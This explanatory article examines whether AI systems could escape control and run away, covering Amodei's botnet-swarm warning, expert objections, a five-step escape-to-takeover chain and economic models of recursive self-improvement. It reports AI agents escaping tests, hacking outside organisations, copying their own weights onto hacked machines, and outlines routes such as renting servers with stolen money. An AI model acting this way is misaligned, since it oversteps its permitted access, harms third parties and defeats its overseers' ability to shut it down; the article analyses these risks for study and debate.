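# Hardware limits and defensive AI as arguments against runaway loss of control

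## The runaway scenario and the objections to it

Runaway loss of control is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems act outside the limits their operators set, spread or grow more capable faster than people can respond, and become too hard to shut down. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 speech that intelligent machinery could one day "take control" of society (CBS News, *Could AI really take over the internet?*). The worry became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a passage quoted in Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026), he worried that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", at a potential cost of "hundreds of billions of dollars". An agent is an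 AI model that software has connected to tools, so that it can run commands, use websites and work through a long task without a person approving every move. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's wording was more careful than some of the headlines that followed. He wrote of "such a swarm", meaning a stronger version of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that had got out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* describes a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment", misalignment being the gap between what a system pursues and what its developers want. Amodei described what such a swarm could do but did not predict that this would happen. He added that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. He asked the industry to slow down and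 committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, largely agreed within hours and promised the same access.

### A divided reaction

Security professionals were divided within days, as *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, thought persistent swarms could already cause many billions in damage, since agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have global effect. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, argued that thousands of agents making only "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify countered that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible, and expensive, even for AI agents.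 Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and objected to scenarios that come with no explanation of how they get from concept to reality. His objection had merit, because Amodei had given few specifics about how a takeover would happen.

The academics who spoke to CBS News mostly doubted the headline claim, but several were alarmed anyway. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the internet, with its millions of routers from different manufacturers, has "no central switch to flip and no single operating system to compromise". Moshe Vardi of Rice University cared less about whether all of it could go down, because "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". The two statements are compatible, but in a fair amount of the September argument, one side defended Vardi's while the other attacked Misra's.

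Some critics disputed that the July agents had gone rogue. Misra told the Associated Press, in a story Hürriyet Daily News ran as *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security of the test environment was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and member of an OpenAI risk council, called the episode negligence. If they are right, a competent operator could prevent a repeat fairly easily. The size of the danger changes less, because a swarm that wrecks systems in pursuit of a test score does the same damage as one that has gone rogue.

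A month later, Anthropic supplied some of the missing detail in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which argued from simplified tests that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. The Korea Times noted in *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) that the tests left out some security measures and did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Reactions were similar to those in September. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration", while Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was worth considering but its likelihood unknown. More than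 100 independent experts advised on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the report describes the risk as "unusually ambiguous" and finds that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but below the level needed for loss of control.

By November the idea had reached the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was behind outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

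### Models, weights and botnets

Several of the objections concern the hardware that AI models need. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, plus ordinary software that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, chips process huge quantities of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs improve. The developer can then copy the file and run it on as many chips as it has. Training a leading model occupies a very large number of chips at once for weeks or months. Running one copy takes far fewer, but the copy needs them for as long as it runs. Researchers use the word "compute" for the processing that chips do to train models, run them and test new research ideas. Companies do most of this in data centres, which house thousands of specialised chips with the power and cooling they need.

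An escaped system would therefore need a copy of its weights and hardware able to run them, but it would not have to repeat its training. How hard the weights are to get depends on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, where they can monitor customers' requests and refuse them. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run without supervision. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described cases of malicious users switching to open models after they ran into the safeguards on Anthropic's model, Claude.

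Botnets don't require AI. Ten years ago the malicious program Mirai took over cameras and routers by trying 64 combinations of common default usernames and passwords, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese column prompted by Amodei's warning. The column also reports that American, German and Canadian authorities acted jointly on 19 March 2026 against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices. The devices' owners had kept paying for the electricity while the botnets' operators sold access to other criminals.

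A hijacked camera can flood a website with junk traffic, but it cannot run anything close to a leading AI model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, based an objection on this difference in comments to Sabin. He argued that an ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing to maintain, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and compute, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The swarm can use a commercial model, whose provider can cut it off, or an open one, in which case somebody has to pay for the chips.

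### Breakout and independent hosting

How much hardware limits constrain the AI depends on where the model runs, which Amodei's phrase does not specify. The AI might stay in a data centre and use stolen devices the way human criminals do, in which case the devices need no special chips. Or it might run on the stolen devices.

In a breakout, agents act on outside systems while the model still runs on its operator's machines. Anthropic has described a clear case from its own testing, in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet. Three of the company's models broke into three outside organisations during such tests, though the operator could still end the run.

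In independent hosting, the model itself runs on hardware that its developer does not control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risk, gave the Associated Press an example in which an AI system rents chips from a cloud provider and pays the bill, or runs on chips that a customer is paying for without the customer noticing. "They can't unplug you," he said. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has demonstrated a version of this in the laboratory. Its agents hacked vulnerable machines, copied their own weights onto them and started working replicas, as Live Science reported in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents getting out of control by themselves.

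Two of the most common replies to Amodei work against different stages of the scenario. The reply that a runaway system would need a data centre works against independent hosting, but not against a breakout, when the swarm is already in a data centre that the developer is paying for. Somebody could switch the system off at that stage, but this reply is much weaker once the system is hosted independently, because the developer no longer controls the hardware. A critic who relies on both replies has to show that a system cannot get from breakout to independent hosting, say by renting servers with stolen money while the original copy is still running. The model that breaks out also need not be the one that ends up hosted independently. In Anthropic's October experiments, an agent pooled the computing power of cheap devices to run other models.

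### The five steps and where each objection bites

The full runaway scenario is a chain of five steps.

1. **Escape.** Agents get outside the limits their operator set, through a software flaw, a configuration mistake or stolen credentials.
2. **Finding hardware.** The system secures compute that its operator cannot withdraw, by hacking, fraud or payment.
3. **Spreading.** It copies itself, or the software through which it controls other machines, faster than defenders can clean up.
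4. **Self-improvement.** Its copies do the research that produces a more capable AI system, which then does more of that research. The usual name is recursive self-improvement.
5. **Power over the physical world.** It gains enough control over electricity, factories, money or people that it no longer depends on human cooperation.

Amodei's botnet scenario requires only the steps up to and including spreading. A proof that AI cannot improve itself without limit would not refute his botnet claim, though it would count against his further claim that the damage would keep growing. The steps could also happen in a different order. An AI system could improve itself first, inside a company and on the company's own chips, and so be far more capable than today's systems by the time it escapes. In June, Anthropic warned that AI systems that build and improve themselves may arrive sooner than expected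 (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

One objection is that limited compute would make it hard for a runaway AI to acquire hardware and to spread, since every extra copy needs chips. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that agents would have to obtain advanced semiconductors, which are scarce and subject to export restrictions, and that they would need human help to do so on any scale. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas applied the same reasoning to criminals who use AI. Compute limits could also slow self-improvement, because AI research uses chips to run experiments, though how much they would slow it is disputed.

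One objection to the runaway scenario applies only to self-improvement. Its proponents argue that each further gain in capability takes more research effort than the last, or needs inputs that better software cannot replace, so progress would level off.

AI's dependence on infrastructure is mainly an objection to the last step of the runaway scenario. Power stations, cooling systems and chip factories need people to run and repair them, so an AI that lost those people would eventually lose its hardware. But damaging infrastructure is much easier than running it without people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, but he told CBS News that they might cut off a region by hacking a power station or using an authorised person's credentials to shut it down.

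Defensive AI can find and repair weaknesses before agents escape through them, and it can detect and remove copies while they spread. The benefit will be uneven because a company like Google can shore up its systems, but schools, hospitals and water plants may take years to patch theirs, as the Associated Press story points out. Misra's argument from diversity also applies to the spreading stage, since a trick that works on one router may fail on the next. Zhou and Freeman partly answer him by arguing that ordinary malware carries a fixed set of tricks, whereas an AI could work out how to break into an unfamiliar device on its own.

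The runaway scenario requires every step in a sequence to succeed, so sceptics need only one decisive objection to block a step and everything that depends on it. This advantage shrinks if the same technical progress makes several steps easier at once. If a small model can do what only a large one could do last year, suitable hardware is easier to find and copies spread faster. Better hacking skills help a model both escape and steal compute.

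### Impossible, slow or stoppable

"A runaway cannot happen", "it would be slow" and "we could stop it" are separate claims, but people often treat evidence for one as if it settled another.

Thickstun came close to calling a runaway impossible when he told the Associated Press that the idea of AI popping up everywhere was "completely unrealistic", because the leading models need massive data centres. But his reason applied to the models of 2026, and he said in the same interview that evidence of self-replication on other systems would make the fear more realistic. The October experiments challenge his claim but do not refute it. Zhou and Freeman found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from end to end, but only in simplified tests with some security measures removed. Models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or fewer could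 do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on household devices might need days to double in number, but they still think that it "would be challenging to shut down" because it has no central point to shut off. If doubling took three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month and about a million in two months. For comparison, Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet of 2025, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. This calculation assumes an endless supply of vulnerable devices and defenders who never remove an infection, so real growth would be slower. A doubling time of days gives defenders weeks to respond, but that helps only if someone notices the spread and has a way to reverse it.

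An escape can be fast and still easy to stop. Hundreds of agents on a company's own servers may do a lot in an hour, but the company can shut them all down at once. Lee's leash is a claim of this kind, and it leaves open how much damage occurs before anyone stops the agents. In July, OpenAI detected its agents' unusual activity three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

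## Whether AI research by AI sustains its own acceleration

Self-improvement, the fourth step of the runaway scenario, rests on an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He wrote that a machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good was right that there is a loop, but in most fields people make the easy discoveries first. Economists have found that industries from farming to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady pace. So the loop speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an early attempt to treat Good's thesis formally, identified this return from putting intelligence back into research as the key issue.

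Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use an imaginary laboratory with a fixed stock of chips to illustrate how AI research by AI could either fizzle out or keep accelerating. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling in efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers and last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the first three last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. That is impossible in reality, so some limit outside the example would have to stop the acceleration.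 Eth and Davidson call this second outcome a software intelligence explosion, meaning acceleration sustained by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

### When progress speeds up

Growth economists have a standard equation for the contest between better researchers and harder problems. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, applies a version of it to AI. In its simplest form it reads:

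dS/dt = S^(1−β) · E^λ

S is the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. E is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working on the same problem at once duplicate work or wait for one another's results.

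Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, E^λ / S^β. If research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as software improves. With β at 0.5 and a fixed staff, a laboratory's growth rate would halve by the time its software was four times as good.

If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour from the same chips, so E rises in proportion to S. This version leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments. Substituting S for E gives a growth rate of S^(λ−β), which rises with S only if λ is greater than β, meaning r = λ/β exceeds 1.

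Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, so that r is 1.2. The growth rate is then S^0.1, and each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months and the eleventh takes three months. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by about 0.93, so the second takes 6.4 months and the eleventh takes a year.

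Over the first two or three doublings, an observer with noisy data would struggle to tell these cases apart, but they end very differently. With r at 1.2, the doubling times add up to about seven and a half years, at which point the equation gives infinite software and clearly no longer applies. With r at 0.8, progress keeps slowing but never stops, so an r below 1 does not impose a ceiling. Critics who say that AI cannot improve itself without limit are surely right, but the limit has to come from something else, such as the least computation that a task requires.

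Researchers can make a first estimate of r from the record of human research, before AI takes over the work. Software improves at a steady rate only when growth in effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, which happens when software grows λ/β times as fast as effort. So r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### What the historical record gives

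The estimate needs one growth rate for software and another for effort, and both are hard to measure. Eth and Davidson draw on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running models of equal performance fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months.

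Later estimates haven't converged. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists one estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year for the main phase of training, and others of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole development process. Another study it lists found gains of only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

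For research effort, the usual stand-in is the number of researchers in a field, which misses any change in their quality or equipment. Dividing one rate by the other gave Eth and Davidson these central estimates:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of game-playing AI | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
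| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to current AI, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson calculated the last estimate themselves by dividing a 28% annual improvement in a typical algorithm by 7% growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, and they warn readers to be especially skeptical of it. None of the estimates comes from language models, although unpublished work at Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for them.

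Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the stock of chips stops growing, which leaves open whether AI research by AI would sustain its own acceleration.

Forethought's median estimate of these returns is 1.2. It starts with 1.4 from image recognition, doubles that because efficient training also yields more capable models, and raises the result to about 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training run. It then cuts the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before AI takes over the research. Only the 1.4 is a measurement. Without the initial doubling, the same steps would end near 0.6. Forethought's full range is 0.4 to 3.6,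 and it gives a probability of about 60% that progress speeds up once AI does the research.

### How far a software explosion might go

Forethought also tried to forecast the size of the explosion. Its simulation begins when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The authors guess that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They ran many simulations with different values and found a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which wrote mostly incoherent text, to ChatGPT.

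The forecast of three years of progress in one depends little on runaway growth. Forethought credits half of recent AI progress to software and half to extra compute, so software that improves eight times as fast delivers four years of overall progress per year from the first day. The forecast requires only that this initial jump doesn't fade too quickly. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered about a sixth of the distance to those limits, and progress slows from then on. The forecast of ten years in one, however, needs favourable returns that last and limits that are very far away.

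Forethought puts those limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first AI that can automate AI research. It estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that training the first automated researcher would take about 10^28. Closing that gap would yield about four orders of magnitude, or two to six allowing for uncertainty. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 for learning better than the brain does, through cleaner data, longer study and algorithms that biology couldn't build.

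The second part is close to guesswork, as they admit. The largest gain in training efficiency Epoch had documented was about two orders of magnitude in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose scepticism Forethought cites, doubt that a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude. If they are right, AI would advance by about one more year's worth of progress at recent rates before it needed more chips.

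Training time might also slow the loop, since each new generation of AI can take months to train. Forethought tested this by making its simulated developers spend part of every efficiency gain on shorter training runs, and the results hardly changed. In a second test, AI sped up research gradually before full automation, as has happened in practice. The probability of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, but Forethought had also chosen more generous values for r and for the distance to the limits. Forethought calls the analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

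### The strength of the loop in 2026

The forecasts above start from full automation, but a feedback loop can form before then. Tom Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong this loop already was in September 2026. Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", since some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own progress and others only to full automation. They try to detect self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress even if outside inputs such as human labour or training compute do not grow. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme, where capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

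Their condition uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms along two paths. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI more capable, which helps it do research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path, add the two products and check whether the sum exceeds 1. In the simple equation above, the product is 1−β for the first path and λ for the second. The sum exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, so the test reduces to r > 1.

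Real AI research doesn't turn better software into research effort at a fixed rate, so the authors rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers. The first is r, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of capability on research effort. The third is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they take from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

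Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for the second number, the research effort that a point of capability actually adds, so they estimated it indirectly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

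Plausible changes to the inputs could strengthen or reverse the conclusion. The fourfold gain comes from a survey of Anthropic's own employees, and the authors think it is very likely too high. But the 9% gain per point is an average over a year and a half. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The value of r matters as much. Using the tenfold estimate of annual efficiency gains in the same formula, with growth in research effort unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%. Research effort has almost certainly grown faster too, so this does not show that AI research already sustains its own acceleration. But the conclusion that it does not yet do so depends on numbers that differ threefold between competent estimates.

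The evidence that the loop is strengthening is more consistent, although it comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of next step in research projects with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

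Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for better data, above all on how fast their algorithms are improving. OpenAI has provided some of this data. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, it published how much its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had improved over time, and proposed that the industry use this measure to track the pace of progress.

### AI's share of the work

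Anthropic publishes a measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI. The share that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. In more than 90% of the work, AI either led a task under human supervision or collaborated with people. Anthropic produced the ratings itself, using a scale from Epoch AI.

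In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam noted that Anthropic reported no research tasks in the same chart that AI had completed autonomously. He also cited figures that OpenAI had released on its own models. Those models succeeded without human help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the length of task they could complete with 80% reliability was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average.

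Benchmarks had suggested that models could complete much longer tasks. METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability, and Naam extrapolated about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the figure from OpenAI's research. He acknowledges that the tasks differ. Still, fully autonomous research requires completing many tasks in sequence over weeks or months, which a system cannot do if it needs human help every few short tasks.

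Naam thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller gap, since their 9% is more than half of the required 15%. Doubts about self-reported productivity could explain much of the difference. In a METR survey, which also relied on self-reports, technical workers said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. With 1.4 in place of Anthropic's fourfold gain, the formula would require a loop about seven times stronger.

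Naam's evidence is good against claims that AI can already run a laboratory by itself, but weaker on whether AI speeds up research. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes may still save its user half the day, so the share of tasks that AI finishes alone does not show how fast the whole project moves.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Measures of the speed of AI progress are more direct evidence, and they changed during 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the length of task AI could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, previously every seven. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the answer depended on the index. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend in Epoch's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess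 was that Anthropic's version contained more coding and agent tasks, which he considered more important for starting a feedback loop.

Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one. By the time its models reach it, the company plans to have stronger protection against model theft and closer monitoring of its AI development. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that research might accelerate a great deal before AI fully automated it. In August Anthropic again said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and invited METR to check.

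According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence came from test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones. Around October 2025, the scores began rising about twice as fast. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the change but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

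This finding supersedes Anthropic's August assessment and is the best evidence against the view that research would go just as fast without AI. A day after the company accepted that its pace might have doubled, Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. The finding does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, though. A one-time increase in the pace of progress would not be enough, because a self-sustaining loop would keep increasing the pace even if the company stopped adding chips and staff, and Anthropic was adding computing power throughout.

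There are also reasons to be cautious about the 80% figure. METR is independent, but the data belong to Anthropic, which redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) limits the finding to "certain tasks", and METR mainly measured tasks that are easy to score. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He considers the unreleased models decisive and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR reported seeing no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would matter a great deal for r, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

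### Full automation and acceleration

METR's finding shows that progress can accelerate before AI can do all AI research, which is when much of the public argument expects progress to run away. If compute contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress and still contributes the same amount, software must have improved about three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. That speedup is already within the range of 2 to 32 times that Forethought assumed for full automation, even though people still supervise the work.

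Full automation might also change little at first. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable once AI can match human researchers at equal cost. A company that replaced its researchers with AI at that cost would get the same research for the same money. The big jump in Forethought's model comes from assuming 900 times as much research labour.

Such a jump is plausible because, by Eth and Davidson's estimate, the compute used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first AI to match human experts may do so by thinking for a very long time. If it needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies supply the labour of only a few thousand experts. People would then have some warning while efficiency gains reduced the compute needed.

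Even a large jump may be temporary if AI helps with only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves one algorithm while another limits overall progress. Suppose that two processes each use half of the compute in a training run. Making the first infinitely efficient only halves the total compute, and further progress has to come from the second. AI should help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as when making code run faster, and less with new designs that need expensive tests. Cunningham and colleagues also think that an acceleration confined to easily checked fields, such as software and mathematics, is likelier in the near term than one across all abilities. This offers limited reassurance about a runaway scenario, because it is also easy to check whether a hacking attempt has worked.

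An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI has taken over the research, software doubles in the first month and r is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year, which they compare to today's rate of progress from software, hardware and spending combined. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19 days, 12 days and then about a week. In the slower case, a company could plausibly notice what was happening and still have time to respond, but it would be dealing with systems that had already replaced its researchers.

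## Whether a fixed stock of chips caps AI research

The condition r > 1 comes from an equation in which research effort consists entirely of thinking, but AI research also needs experiments. Theory rarely shows in advance whether a new training method will work, so researchers test it by training models, which occupies chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models, and the other 90% to experiments and other training that never directly shaped a public product.

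Sceptics' main objection to a software intelligence explosion rests on this need for experiments. If a company replaced its researchers with a million AI systems but had no more chips than before, those systems would soon be waiting for chips to run their experiments. Careful planning would get more out of each experiment for a while, but progress would then slow because later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones. The AI researchers would also run on chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

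Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls the limit on chips the best objection to a software explosion, but argues that the objection probably doesn't hold until late in the process.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

Davidson makes the objection precise with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs:

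Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more compute per unit of labour. Compute and labour are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

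If today's compute, labour and pace are all set to 1 and only labour grows, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero. At ρ = −0.4, for example, a thousandfold increase in labour reduces L^ρ to 0.063. As labour grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the pace approaches (αK^ρ)^(1/ρ), which is α^(1/ρ) when K is 1. Adding researchers cannot push the pace above this ceiling.

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace. With ρ = −0.2, it rises to 0.5^(−5), or 32 times. At ρ = 0, σ equals 1 and the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α), the Cobb–Douglas case, which has no ceiling. The table shows the pace of progress relative to today's, with compute fixed.

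| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 19.9 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The three columns are still close together after a tenfold rise in labour, but after a thousandfold rise the first and last differ by a factor of more than six. A company that had only begun to replace its researchers would therefore learn little about its own ceiling from its early results.

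A ceiling on the pace of research does not limit how capable AI can become. Suppose that software now improves threefold a year and that unlimited AI labour immediately raises the pace to 5.7 times today's, the lowest ceiling in the table. Suppose also that β, which measures how fast discoveries get harder, is 0.5. The growth rate is then inversely proportional to the square root of the level of software, so it returns to today's rate once software is 32 times as good as it is now. Software would reach that level in about 18 months, compared with a little over three years at today's rate. So even a low ceiling, which rules out a runaway, could let a company make three years of software progress in half the time.

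### Estimates borrowed from factories

The height of the ceiling depends on ρ, which nobody had measured for AI research when this argument began. Epoch AI acknowledged this in a post that Davidson quotes, and used a figure from manufacturing instead. Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that with complementarity this strong, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't reconstruct the tenfold figure, but he agrees that a ceiling of about six times today's pace would rule out a very fast explosion. He was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

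He doubts that any of these estimates carry over to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would multiply it by thousands or more. Nobody has tested the formula in that range. This is a sound reason to distrust a ceiling of six, but not to expect the true figure to be higher rather than lower.

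Studies over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms at first have too few machines to make good use of many new workers, but in time invent methods suited to the new mix of workers and machines. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years, but part of that reorganisation may depend on experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not finish AI research in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to end and some discoveries have to follow others.

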